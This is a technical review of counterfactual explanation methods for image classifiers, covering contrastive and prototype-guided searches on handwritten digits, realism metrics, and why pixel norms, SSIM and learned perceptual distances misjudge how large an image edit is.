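Dhurandhar and colleagues modelled their explanations on medical diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu and not pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever are *pertinent positives*, findings whose presence supports the diagnosis. Sputum and chills are *pertinent negatives*, findings whose absence rules out pneumonia. The Contrastive Explanations Method looks for both in an image, treating the black background as absence and the bright strokes as presence.

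A pertinent negative is the least ink that changes a digit's class when the search adds it. In one of the paper's examples, a short horizontal line at the top of a 3 would make the classifier read it as a 5. Part of the explanation for the label 3 is therefore that this line is missing. The 3 with the line added is a counterfactual, and the line is its edit. To find it, the search minimises

c·f(x0 + δ) + β·‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ·‖x0 + δ − AE(x0 + δ)‖₂²

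Only the last term is new. It involves an autoencoder, AE, explained below.

A pertinent positive is the least ink that is enough, on its own, for the classifier to keep the original class. The formula looks almost the same:

c·f(δ) + β·‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ·‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

For a pertinent positive, δ is the part of the digit that remains, and the classifier receives only that part. The prediction term f falls as the score for the original class rises relative to the others. Because δ is what remains, the elastic net measures the distance from a blank image, and a small value means that the search has erased most of the digit. Only the pertinent negatives test whether small edits to an original make good explanations.

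An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a shorter code and then rebuilds the image from it. This one reduces 784 pixel values to a 14 by 14 grid of numbers. After training on digits, it should rebuild digits well and unfamiliar arrays badly, so the squared difference between an image and its reconstruction roughly measures distance from the data manifold. Dhurandhar and colleagues added this term because arbitrary pixel changes can also switch the class, and they wanted explanations that match human intuition. They ran the search with γ = 0, which removes the term, and with γ = 100, keeping the L1 weight β at 0.1 throughout.

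Their evidence on MNIST consists mainly of pictures. They found the results without the autoencoder "quite convincing" but often clearer with it. The autoencoder made the line that turns a 4 into a 9 more pronounced, as well as the change from a 7 to a 9. When a 0 became an 8, it led the search to add pixels to the bottom loop, making the two holes similar in size. The clearer edits generally used more ink, so the most readable edit was often not the smallest.

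The only number the paper reports for the digits is a 100% success rate, meaning that every pertinent negative changed the class and every pertinent positive kept it. This is weak evidence that the explanations are good, because the search only accepts images that meet this condition. The adversarial attacks of Chen and colleagues also succeeded every time. Human experts rated the method's explanations for invoices and brain scans, but the paper reports no such ratings for the digits. On 45 invoices with different fraud risks, the experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives.

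### Guiding the search with prototypes

Van Looveren and Klaise illustrate a weakness of the autoencoder term with a handwritten 5. A sparse edit made the classifier label it a 3, although it still looked like a 5. The autoencoder did not prevent this because it had learned to rebuild all ten digits, and a barely altered 5 is still a valid digit.

The same point applies to house prices. Suppose a model values a house below £500,000, and adding bedrooms while changing nothing else raises the predicted value above that figure. The altered house is still fairly similar to houses in general, but it is unlike most houses worth more than £500,000 because its floor area is typical of a cheaper one. A realistic counterfactual should resemble the examples of its new class, which is a stricter requirement than resembling the data as a whole.

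Their remedy is to pull the image towards a *prototype*, a typical example of another class. The algorithm computes it in the latent space, the space of codes that the first half of the autoencoder (the encoder, ENC) produces:

1. Run the classifier on a sample of training images and group them by predicted class.
2. Encode these images and the original.
3. In each class, find the K images whose codes are closest to the original's code, and average their codes. The average is the prototype of that class. The MNIST experiment used K = 5.
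4. Among the classes other than the original's, choose the one with the nearest prototype. According to Seldon's *Counterfactuals guided by prototypes on MNIST*, the closest class to a 7 could be a 9.
5. Add the term θ·‖ENC(x0 + δ) − prototype‖₂² to the quantity that the search minimises, where θ is a weight.

The choice of K is a compromise. A prototype based on very few neighbours lies close to the border between the classes, where digits are less typical. Using the whole class brings in digits that resemble other classes, and Van Looveren and Klaise found that this worsened their realism scores. If no encoder is available, the method uses a real training example as the prototype and measures the distance to it in the original values, as they did for a table of medical measurements.

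Pulling the edited image towards a prototype can change its predicted class even without the prediction loss. When only the classifier's outputs are available, dropping that loss greatly reduces computation because the search no longer has to estimate gradients. In a timing test, 100 steps took 54.64 seconds with estimated gradients and 0.53 seconds with the prototype alone.

### Six versions of the search

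To find out what each term contributes, Van Looveren and Klaise compared six loss functions, A to F. All six contain the elastic net with β = 0.1. Loss A adds only the prediction loss, so only the elastic net restrains the edit. The other five use different combinations of the prediction loss, the autoencoder term and the prototype term.

The experiment used 50 test digits drawn at random from each of the ten classes. Every search was run with three random seeds, which gave 1,500 counterfactuals per loss. The classifier was a small convolutional network with a test accuracy of 98.6%. The autoencoder weight γ was 100 whenever the loss included that term. The prototype weight θ was 200, or 100 when the loss also included the autoencoder term.

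To score realism, they introduced two measures, which they named IM1 and IM2. Both need extra autoencoders, each trained on a single class. Write x for the counterfactual, AEₙ for the autoencoder of its new class and AEₒ for the autoencoder of its original class. Then

IM1 = ‖x − AEₙ(x)‖₂² / (‖x − AEₒ(x)‖₂² + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a 5 has turned into a convincing 6, the autoencoder for 6s should rebuild it with a smaller error than the one for 5s, and the ratio should be below 1. If it is still a 5 with a few stray specks, the ratio should be above 1.

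IM2 compares two reconstructions with each other, one from the new class's autoencoder and one from an autoencoder trained on all digits:

IM2 = ‖AEₙ(x) − AE(x)‖₂² / (‖x‖₁ + ε)

A low IM2 means that the two autoencoders rebuild nearly the same picture, which Van Looveren and Klaise take as a sign that the image fits both its new class and the data as a whole. The 5 that the classifier labelled a 3 had an IM1 of 1.81 and an IM2 of 0.15. Adding the prototype term turned the same original into a 6, with an IM1 of 1.04 and an IM2 of 0.12.

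The averages for the six losses are as follows. The 2019 preprint and the version published in 2021 give the same figures.

| Loss | Terms besides the elastic net | Gradient steps | Seconds | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | prediction | 5,158 | 13.06 | 1.56 | 0.165 |
| B | prediction, autoencoder | 2,380 | 8.40 | 1.36 | 0.160 |
| C | prediction, prototype | 835 | 3.06 | 1.16 | 0.109 |
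| D | prediction, autoencoder, prototype | 497 | 2.31 | 1.21 | 0.126 |
| E | prototype | 777 | 1.93 | 1.10 | 0.110 |
| F | autoencoder, prototype | 1,116 | 4.01 | 1.19 | 0.127 |

Loss A produced the smallest elastic-net distances of the six, as expected, since it is the only loss that restrains the edit with that distance alone. It also had the worst IM1 and IM2 scores and took the longest. The images are consistent with the scores. When the searches changed the classifier's prediction from 2 to 0, the images from A and B still looked like a 2, while all four losses with a prototype gave a clear 0.

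The difference in speed is weak evidence about how well the elastic net works as a distance. Most of the running time with Loss A went to finding a suitable prediction weight c, and a better rule for choosing c would narrow the gap.

The difference in IM1 is too large to be explained by sampling error. The 95% confidence bounds are 0.03 or less on either side, although the 1,500 results per loss come from only 500 different digits, so they are not fully independent. Even the best average, 1.10 for loss E, is above 1, which would suggest that the original class's autoencoder often still rebuilt the image at least as well as the new class's. But averaging ratios biases the result upwards (2 and 0.5 average 1.25), so the edited images may be somewhat better than the averages suggest.

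The searches had no prescribed target class, so the losses also produced different mixes of classes. Van Looveren and Klaise list the new classes for a larger set of roughly 5,000 images per loss. The classifier labelled 26% of the images from loss A as 8s, compared with 52% for B and 12% for C. If autoencoders rebuild some digits more easily than others, part of the difference in IM1 could come from these different mixes.

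A separate statistical test avoids this problem because it treats each new class on its own and does not use autoencoders. It compares the counterfactuals with real test digits of the same class, using 256 values from the classifier's last layer before the output. The test first picks the loss whose images are closest to the real digits, then checks whether the images from the other losses are significantly further away. In classes with more than 200 images per loss, it mainly rejected losses A and B. The same classifier assigned the new labels, so these images differed from real members of their new class even in the values the classifier used to label them.

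When run on all classes together, the same test rarely rejected loss A, which was misleading. Van Looveren and Klaise explain that most of these counterfactuals still resemble their originals but the classifier labels them differently, which makes them "akin to adversarial examples". A mixed set of barely altered 2s, 5s and 7s closely resembles a set of real digits, so any check of realism that ignores the intended class can miss such failures.

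### Doubts about the realism scores

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tested the scores used to evaluate counterfactuals. They compared three methods on MNIST: a gradient search with an L1 penalty (following Wachter and colleagues), Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype-guided search, and a generative model that produces the whole counterfactual. They also trained a second classifier, which they call an oracle, from a different random starting point and counted how often it agreed with the label that the first classifier gave the counterfactual. Tiny adversarial changes tend to work only on the network they were made for, so an oracle should give many of these images a different label.

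The table gives their results. The size column shows the L1 norm plus the L2 norm, with no squaring or weighting. Hvilshøj and colleagues also call this sum the elastic-net distance, but it differs from the one used in the searches above.

| Method | Size of edit | IM1 | Oracle agreement, pixels −0.5 to 0.5 | Oracle agreement, pixels 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 search | 16.07 | 0.99 | 73% | 48% |
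| Prototype-guided search | 42.76 | 0.99 | 38% | 39% |
| Generative model | 99.17 | 0.88 | 93% | 92% |

IM1 showed no difference between the L1 search and the prototype-guided search. Agreement with the oracle was higher for the L1 search, and Hvilshøj and colleagues thought the two kinds of image looked about equally poor in most cases. These results seem to contradict the A–F experiment, but the comparison differs because their L1 search has no squared L2 term and uses a different prediction loss. They also ran the prototype method with the default parameters of the Alibi library, which may not match the weights of 100 and 200 in the original experiment. The advantage of prototypes may therefore depend on carefully chosen settings.

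The autoencoders may explain some of the disagreement. Hvilshøj and colleagues used the same architecture but trained it for 50 passes through the data, while Van Looveren and Klaise trained the class-specific autoencoders for 30. If an autoencoder becomes good enough to rebuild digits of any class, IM1 is close to 1 and IM2 is close to 0 for every image. This fits the later study's average IM2 of 0.0053 for the prototype-guided images, about a twentieth of the value for loss C on the same pixel scale. Hvilshøj and colleagues suspect that tiny changes add almost nothing to the reconstruction error, even when the autoencoder fails to preserve them. They also note that no standard set of trained autoencoders exists, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

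In one example, an almost completely black image got a better IM2 score than a recognisable 8, probably because an image with almost nothing in it is easy to rebuild. IM2 also depends on the scale used for pixel values. On a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, each black pixel adds 0.5 to the L1 norm in the denominator, so an entirely black image has a norm of 392, compared with zero on a scale from 0 to 1. When Hvilshøj and colleagues moved the same counterfactuals to the 0-to-1 scale and retrained the autoencoders, the average IM2 rose by a factor of between 3.7 and 8.6, depending on the method.

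Schut and colleagues had already dropped IM2 in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) because it did not distinguish realistic images of the target class from unrelated ones. Using autoencoders trained only on MNIST, they scored real MNIST digits of the target class, which are as realistic as a counterfactual can be, and random images from EMNIST, a related collection that includes handwritten letters. IM1 scores differed significantly between the two groups, but IM2 scores did not.

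Hvilshøj and colleagues likewise conclude that IM1 works reasonably well for comparing averages on MNIST, but they would not rely on it for single images. A 1 changed into a 7 scored twice as well as one changed into a 0, though both looked about equally realistic. On photographs of faces, IM1 was misleading. It ranked the generative model last, at 1.03 against 0.98 for the L1 search, although the oracle agreed with the generative model most often.

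The agreement percentage also depends partly on the particular oracle, because an edit that only just crosses one classifier's border may not cross another's. For the L1 search, the oracle's agreement fell from 73% to 48% on the same images when the pixel scale changed and the oracle was newly trained.

These criticisms weaken the case for prototypes more than the case against loss A, because the images that still looked like a 2 and the class-by-class test do not depend on IM1 or IM2. Hvilshøj and colleagues also show that the distance can be smaller for the less convincing edit. In their example, the classifier labels two counterfactuals of a 7 as 9, but one still looks like a 7 while the other looks like a 9. The edit that produced the one resembling a 7 is smaller by an order of magnitude, measured by their sum of L1 and L2.

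### When the smallest edit is known

Nobody knows what the smallest sensible edit to a real digit is, so Hvilshøj and colleagues also used FakeMNIST, an artificial dataset in which the label doesn't depend on the digit. Each image has a random label, and a dot in one of ten pixels in the top left corner indicates which label it is. A correct counterfactual moves the dot and leaves the digit unchanged.

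Both the L1 search and the prototype-guided search altered the digit as well. If the dots are fully white, erasing one and drawing another gives an L1 norm of 2 and an L2 norm of about 1.4. Hvilshøj and colleagues add the two norms, which gives about 3.4 for this edit. By the same measure, their L1 search averaged 11.6 and the prototype-guided search 47.4. The generative model left the digit unchanged and averaged 6.8, but it was used to explain a different classifier, so the methods were not tested on quite the same task.

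Moving the dot is the sensible edit and, by these figures, a much smaller one than the searches usually returned, so the distance did not cause this result. Either the searches stopped at poor solutions or the classifier had learned to respond to irrelevant pixels.

### A 5 that did not become a 1

Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, tried the simplest pixel search on MNIST. They minimised a standard prediction loss plus 0.001 times the L1 norm of the edit, and stopped when the classifier gave the target class a probability of 99% or after 500 steps. They had trained the classifier on adversarial examples as well as ordinary digits, which usually makes counterfactuals easier to read. Even so, many of several dozen attempts failed to produce a convincing image. In their printed example, a 5 that should have become a 1 is covered in noise and, in their judgement, does not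 look like any digit.

The noise only partly counts against small edits, because this search was not well suited to finding them. It had no squared L2 term and used Adam, a general-purpose optimiser that barely lowered the L1 norm in Chen and colleagues' experiments. It also stopped as soon as the classifier was confident, without shrinking the edit afterwards. Increasing the L1 weight did not help, because the search then failed to reach the target class, according to Theobald and colleagues.

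The target digit was also unusually hard to reach. In the larger set that Van Looveren and Klaise generated, only 46 of the 5,375 images from loss A ended up as a 1. But the pixel search failed for other digits too. In the shorter 2024 conference version, Theobald and colleagues show six other changes, including a 3 to an 8 and a 4 to a 7. Although they chose the L1 weight by eye to get the best pictures, the search did not produce images that belonged to the target class.

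## Why pixel norms misjudge the size of an image change

Some of the failures on handwritten digits came from the search or the classifier, and improving either one might fix them. But pixel norms also have faults that don't depend on the classifier. Critics raise three objections: pixel norms ignore how pixels are arranged, they don't match people's judgments of which images are similar, and distances become nearly equal in spaces with many dimensions. For counterfactuals, the first objection matters most and the third matters least.

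### Shuffling the pixels

Applying the same random shuffle to the pixels of an original image and its counterfactual turns both into static, but each pixel is still paired with the same pixel in the other image. The pixel changes are therefore the same numbers in a different order, so L0, L1, L2 and every other Lp norm stay the same. (An Lp norm raises each absolute change to the power p, adds the results and takes the pth root. L∞, the limit as p grows, is the largest single change.) The elastic-net distance doesn't change either, since both its terms are sums over pixels.

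In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) added random noise to a photograph, then rearranged the pixels of the clean and noisy versions in the same order, which sorted the clean pixels by brightness. Every Lp distance between the two versions stayed the same, but the noise was far more visible after sorting.

Suppose we shuffle the original image's pixels and rewire the classifier's inputs to match, so that it gives the same scores as before. The prediction term and the distance are then unchanged for any edit shuffled the same way, so the search has the same solution in shuffled order. Any information the search uses about which pixels are neighbours therefore comes from the classifier, not the distance term.

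Changing the exponent p does not solve the problem, because a smooth edit and a shuffled copy of it have the same norm for every p. The choice of p can make an edit look less speckled, though, because it affects how many pixels change and by how much. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) varied p from 1 to 2 on four image collections and nine network architectures, and measured how sparse the edits were and how smoothly they varied from pixel to pixel. Values between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between the two, although the optimum depended on the network and the data.

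### A line moved by one pixel

The table compares three changes to a black image of 28 by 28 pixels with a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 28 pixels tall, to show how large the errors can be. The figures for brightening are calculated as if the white line could also become brighter.

| Change | L1 | L2 | Elastic net, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the line sideways by one pixel | 56 | 7.5 | 61.6 |
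| Delete the line | 28 | 5.3 | 30.8 |
| Brighten the whole image by 0.05 | 39.2 | 1.4 | 5.9 |

Deleting the line changes 28 pixels from white to black and leaves the picture empty. Moving it changes the same 28 pixels and also turns 28 black pixels white. The move is therefore the larger change by both norms, although most people would hardly notice it and would certainly notice the deletion.

Adjusting β cannot correct this, because the move has twice the L1 norm and twice the squared L2 norm of the deletion, so its elastic-net distance is exactly twice as large at every β. That distance is also the same whether the line moves one pixel or ten, and it would not change if the 28 white pixels were scattered at random over the black background.

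This also leaves a search without guidance. Moving a thin line from ten pixels away from its target position to nine does not reduce the L1 or L2 distance to the target image, so a gradient step does not move the line closer. *SpectralSplats* (2026) reports a practical case of this problem in fitting 3D models of dogs to video. As the starting position moved further from the correct one, optimisation based on pixel differences deteriorated faster than the paper's own method for nearly all the dogs.

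Thin features are the worst case. Deleting a line w pixels wide produces an L1 distance of 28w, while moving it by one pixel produces a distance of 56, because only its two edges change. The distances are equal when the line is two pixels wide, and for wider lines the move is the smaller edit. The error therefore depends on how far a shape moves relative to its thickness.

Shifting and rotating a real photograph slightly can also produce a large pixel distance. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) give two examples from CIFAR10, a dog and a horse. In each image, these small movements changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values and produced an L2 norm of at least 15.83 out of a maximum of 55.43, but the animal remained easy to recognise.

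The natural way to change a digit's class in a counterfactual may be to bend or tilt a stroke. Under a pixel norm, the size of this edit includes both erasing the old stroke and drawing the new one. A search for the smallest edit will instead fade the stroke or add a grey patch if either also changes the class.

### Equal error, unequal damage

Wang and Bovik also compared altered versions of a photograph of Einstein by their mean squared error, which is the squared L2 norm of the change divided by the number of pixels. Six versions had almost the same error, between 306 and 313 for pixel values from 0 to 255. Two of them, one slightly brighter and one with stretched contrast, look nearly as good as the original. The other four are obviously damaged, two by different kinds of noise, one by blurring and one by heavy compression. Small shifts, rotations and a slight zoom gave errors between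 577 and 873 with little visible loss. The squared L2 distance from the original is nearly three times as large for a slightly shifted version as for a very noisy one.

The examples show that large mismatches exist, but not how common they are. Wang and Bovik selected the distortions themselves, used a single photograph and left readers to judge the results by eye.

They trace the problem to several assumptions behind the norms, besides the assumption that arrangement does not matter. One is that the sign of a change does not matter. Adding 20 grey levels to every pixel makes a picture a little brighter, while randomly adding or subtracting 20 at each pixel covers it in grain, yet both changes produce a mean squared error of 400. Another is that every pixel matters equally. Noise of uniform strength stands out on smooth areas such as a face but disappears into textured ones, an effect known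 as masking.

### Comparing patterns with SSIM

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, is a widely used alternative, which Wang and Bovik helped develop. It compares small windows taken from the same place in two images. For windows x and y with average brightness μ, standard deviation σ and covariance σxy, it multiplies three terms:

SSIM = (2μxμy + C₁)/(μx² + μy² + C₁) × (2σxσy + C₂)/(σx² + σy² + C₂) × (σxy + C₃)/(σxσy + C₃)

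The first term compares brightness, the second contrast, and the third whether light and dark pixels occur in the same places. The small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by zero. A program computes this product in a window that slides across the image and usually averages the results. Identical images score 1, and lower scores mean less similar images.

SSIM depends on how pixels are arranged, because shuffling the whole image changes which pixels share a window. It also distinguishes the six Einstein images that have equal squared error. The brighter one scores 0.987, the one with stretched contrast scores 0.928, and the four damaged ones score between 0.576 and 0.730.

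Small movements remain a problem, since the two shifted pictures of Einstein score 0.404 and 0.399, lower than any of the damaged versions. Wang and Bovik acknowledge this weakness and describe a variant that compares wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. Wavelets are short wave patterns, and a small shift changes their phase consistently without changing the relations between them. Under this variant, both shifted pictures score 0.933 and the four damaged ones score between 0.603 and 0.814.

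SSIM does even worse on the white line. With windows of 8 by 8 pixels, the line near the middle and the usual constants (0.0001, 0.0009 and 0.00045), the average score is 0.62 for deleting the line, 0.53 for moving it and 0.38 for brightening the image, so SSIM rates the deletion as the mildest change. When the line moves, windows that contain both its old and new positions have brightness and contrast terms equal to 1, but a pattern term of about −0.14 because the two lines never overlap. When the image is brightened, the score falls to 0.04 in windows that were entirely black, because even a faint grey is a large relative change there. Scans of digits consist mostly of such black windows, so SSIM is a doubtful choice for them.

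*Understanding SSIM* (2020) gives further examples of failure, in which SSIM barely responds to differences in colour and misses changes over large areas of a red door and a window shutter. It also gives large errors between two pictures that look alike unless the viewer zooms in closely. In an example closer to a counterfactual, Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, and the SSIM between the original and the altered picture was 0.95. Adding random noise, which left the person recognisable, gave a lower SSIM, 0.87.

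### Which patch looks closer?

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, measured on a large scale how pixel norms disagree with people. They showed participants recruited online a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and collected about 484,000 choices of which version was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, compression, shifts, warping and errors made by neural networks. Some of the distorted patches came from real software for tasks such as sharpening video or colouring black-and-white photographs.

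They also introduced a new distance, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS. It compares two images by the way a neural network responds to them:

1. Feed both images to a network that can already recognise objects, such as AlexNet or VGG, and record its internal responses at several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, treat the responses as a list of numbers, one per feature that the layer detects, and scale the list to length one.
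3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each difference by a weight for that feature, and add up the squares.
4. Average these sums over all positions in a layer, then add the layers together.

The simplest version learns only the weights from the human choices and keeps the network fixed. There are 1,152 weights for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG.

The table shows how often each measure agreed with an individual person's choice. Guessing would score 50%. The top row shows how often two people would agree with each other, which is far below 100% because many of the choices were close. "Simple distortions" are the noise, blur, shifts and similar changes that the researchers applied directly.

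| Measure | All test sets | Simple distortions | Output of real software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 73.9% | 80.8% | 69.5% |
| L2 | 63.2% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% |
| AlexNet, all features weighted equally | 68.9% | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet with learned weights | 69.8% | 73.9% | 65.3% |

L2 scores only a little over halfway from guessing to another person's score, and SSIM does no better. L2 does worst on the simple distortions, where it gets about a third of the way. Zhang and colleagues suspect that shifts and warps explain why traditional measures did so poorly there, which would fit the example of the line. Blur probably contributes too, since it can change a picture's appearance a great deal while producing only a small L2 distance.

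The column for real software is the fairest test of LPIPS, because LPIPS was trained on the other types of distortion. All the versions that Zhang and colleagues tried scored between 64.0% and 65.3% there, about halfway between L2's score and another person's. Learning the weights improved the results only slightly over the AlexNet features alone.

These results apply only partly to counterfactuals. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches so that people would judge low-level appearance rather than what a picture shows. A counterfactual has to change what the picture shows, at least for the classifier. Their study establishes that L2 is a mediocre guide to visual similarity, but they did not test whether people consider a small L2 edit a small change in meaning.

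### When an edit changes what people see

The experiment by Sharif and colleagues comes closer to that question, because participants had to name what they saw. It had 399 participants and three parts, one each for L0, L2 and L∞. In each part, one group labelled ordinary images, a second labelled versions edited to fool a neural network but not people, and a third labelled versions with edits of similar size intended to fool both. Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten classes. The table gives the share of labels that were correct for the original image.

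| Norm and images | No edit | Edit meant to fool only the network | Edit meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, handwritten digits, 4–5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6, CIFAR10 photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1, CIFAR10 photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The results on digits matter most for counterfactuals. One of the researchers edited 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, trying to make both people and the network misread them while changing as few pixels as possible. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 of 784. An algorithm that tried to fool only the network changed 4.90%, or about 38, in the 68 digits where it succeeded. People almost always misread the hand-edited digits but almost never misread the ones the algorithm edited.

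In this experiment, the L0 norm thus did not distinguish edits that gave the digit a new identity, which would make good counterfactuals, from edits that left its identity intact, which are adversarial examples. If anything, L0 was slightly smaller for the good edits, so pixel norms are not always smaller for meaningless changes.

The photographs provide weaker evidence. Sharif and colleagues found no established limit for an imperceptible L2 change and chose 6 by experiment. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that is about 11% of the full brightness range per value. The standard attack that Chen and colleagues used needed an average L2 norm of 0.392 on the same CIFAR10 collection, so most minimal edits to those images are probably far smaller than 6. At an L∞ of 0.1, even the edits aimed only at the network reduced people's accuracy, which makes that comparison harder to interpret. Naming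 the object is also a coarse test, because two pictures can look quite different and still both show a horse.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies digits edited, within a norm limit, to change the label people give them. Forty people judged the images. When people gave a digit a new label, networks trained to withstand small edits tended to agree with them less often than other networks did. Training a classifier to treat every edit below a given norm as harmless can therefore teach it to ignore changes that matter.

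*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tests distance measures against the smallest image changes people notice. If a distance matched human perception, all just-noticeable changes would be about the same size by that distance. This was not true of any measure tested, including pixel p-norms, SSIM and distances between network responses, although the pixel norm with p = 3 came closest. The earth mover's distance also failed, even though it accounts for arrangement by measuring how far brightness has to travel, so correcting for movement is not enough to match what people notice.

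### How well learned distances work now

LPIPS is less sensitive to movement than SSIM, but not immune to it. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) shifted the reference patches from the study by Zhang and colleagues by a few pixels, assuming that people's answers would stay the same. In a test of whether two patches look identical, the score of a multi-scale version of SSIM fell by almost 12 points with a one-pixel shift and by 18 with a two-pixel shift. With the two-pixel shift, LPIPS with learned weights fell by about 3 points and the paper's own measure by about 1.

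*Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) reports that none of six measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, matched people's tolerance for shifts, rotations and similar changes. Building LPIPS on a network that responds less to position partly remedies this. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that this change raised the rank correlation with human judgements from 0.75 to 0.89 on types of distortion absent from training.

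Perceptual measures also have weaknesses with colour and contrast. *SpectralSplats* got blurrier results when it replaced its pixel loss with LPIPS. This happened because the 3D model and the video differed in colour, and LPIPS can register a global colour difference as a change of structure. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Mantiuk, 2025) tested whether 34 measures reproduce basic properties of human sight. LPIPS reproduced masking, but SSIM gave too much weight to fine detail. The measures generally failed to reproduce contrast constancy, people's tendency to see clearly visible contrasts as equally strong in coarse and fine patterns.

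A more accurate recognition network does not necessarily improve LPIPS. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites evidence that the features of more accurate classifiers can match human choices less well. Its own measure uses no recognition network. It predicts each pixel from its neighbours, and its agreement with human choices improved as the neighbourhood grew. This also supports the objection that Lp norms ignore how pixels are arranged, since the measure relies on relations between neighbouring pixels that those norms leave out.

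DreamSim, a 2023 successor to LPIPS, learned from human judgements of synthetic images and puts more emphasis on content. According to the review in *CLPIPS* (2026), it beats LPIPS in some settings where meaning matters, but even recent measures are still far from agreeing perfectly with people. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that small pixel changes designed to mislead single DreamSim models cut their accuracy almost to zero, which is a serious drawback for any search that minimises such a distance.

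None of these scores directly measures whether an image has kept its meaning. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) warns that a high SSIM or a low LPIPS distance does not guarantee that the objects and spatial relations needed for a task are still there. Learned distances clearly match human judgments of appearance more closely, but a low value does not show that an edit is small in the sense a counterfactual requires.

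### Nearly equal distances in many dimensions

The last objection concerns the number of pixels, since each pixel adds to the number of dimensions. *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (Beyer et al., 1999) proved that, under broad conditions, a point's nearest and farthest neighbours become almost equally distant from it as the number of dimensions grows, so "nearest" means very little.

A simple case shows why. Let two images consist of d values each, all drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For a single pixel with values x and y:

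- The average of (x − y)² is 1/6.
- The average of (x − y)⁴ is 1/15, so the variance of (x − y)² is 1/15 − 1/36 = 7/180, and its standard deviation is about 0.197.

Squared L2 adds up d such terms. Its average is d/6, and because the terms are independent, its standard deviation is 0.197·√d. Dividing the second by the first gives the relative spread:

0.197·√d / (d/6) ≈ 1.18/√d

For a 28 by 28 scan, with d = 784, the relative spread is 4.2%. The average squared distance is about 131, and roughly 95% of image pairs have a squared distance between 120 and 141. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with d = 150,528, the relative spread is 0.3%.

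Changing the norm makes little difference. The same calculation gives a relative spread of 0.71/√d for L1 and about 0.59/√d for unsquared L2. *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, 2001) favours low values of p because they preserve more contrast between distances, which agrees with L1's larger spread here. But both spreads shrink as 1/√d, so L1's advantage is small.

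The calculation describes static, in which every pixel value varies independently. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly related, and the relative spread depends on how many values vary independently, not on the number of pixels. Enlarging images by replacing each pixel with four copies quadruples both the number of dimensions and, as described earlier, every squared L2 distance, so the relative spread does not change. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the data manifold as having far fewer dimensions than the pixel space, and describes images with the much shorter codes of a generative model. If only 20 independent values determined the distance, the formula would give a relative spread of 26%, whatever the number of pixels.

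The theorem also concerns pairs of unrelated points, whereas a counterfactual is designed to be close to its original. Two random images of 784 values are about 11.4 apart in L2, while the edits that Chen and colleagues found for digits had L2 norms of about 2. The theorem does not imply that such small edits are similar in size. The three changes to the white line have L2 norms of 1.4, 5.3 and 7.5, which are clearly different but rank the changes in the wrong order.

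Concentration could still affect methods that begin by looking up a real image of the desired class. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* uses L2 distance to find the scan with a positive diagnosis that is nearest to the patient's scan, then takes pixel values from it. If all positive scans were almost equally far from the patient's, the choice among them would be nearly arbitrary. But brain scans resemble one another in many ways, so the distances between them probably vary more than those between random arrays.

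### Why arrangement matters most

Shrinking the line image separates the effect of pixel arrangement from that of dimension. In a 7 by 7 image, moving a full-height line produces an L1 distance of 14, and deleting it produces 7. The ratio is still two to one, although the image has only 49 dimensions instead of 784. Lowering the resolution would therefore weaken distance concentration, but L1 would still rate moving the line as a larger change than deleting it.

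How much it matters that pixel norms disagree with human judgement depends on what the explanation is for. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* is meant for auditing a classifier, and it argues that a small change that has no medical meaning but produces a diagnosis of disease is exactly what an auditor should find, so an edit that people consider odd or trivial can still be informative. The same edit would mislead a patient or doctor who takes "minimal" to mean that little has changed in the picture. People also differ in their judgements of similarity, with 73.9% agreement in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

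Pixel norms do not depend on how the changed pixels are arranged, and this affects both uses. It follows from the formula for every exponent and every β, so no choice of viewers or threshold can remove the problem. An auditor who limits the L2 norm of the edit will exclude some small movements of an outline while still allowing faint changes across the whole image. The classifier might respond to either, but the search would reveal only its response to the faint changes.

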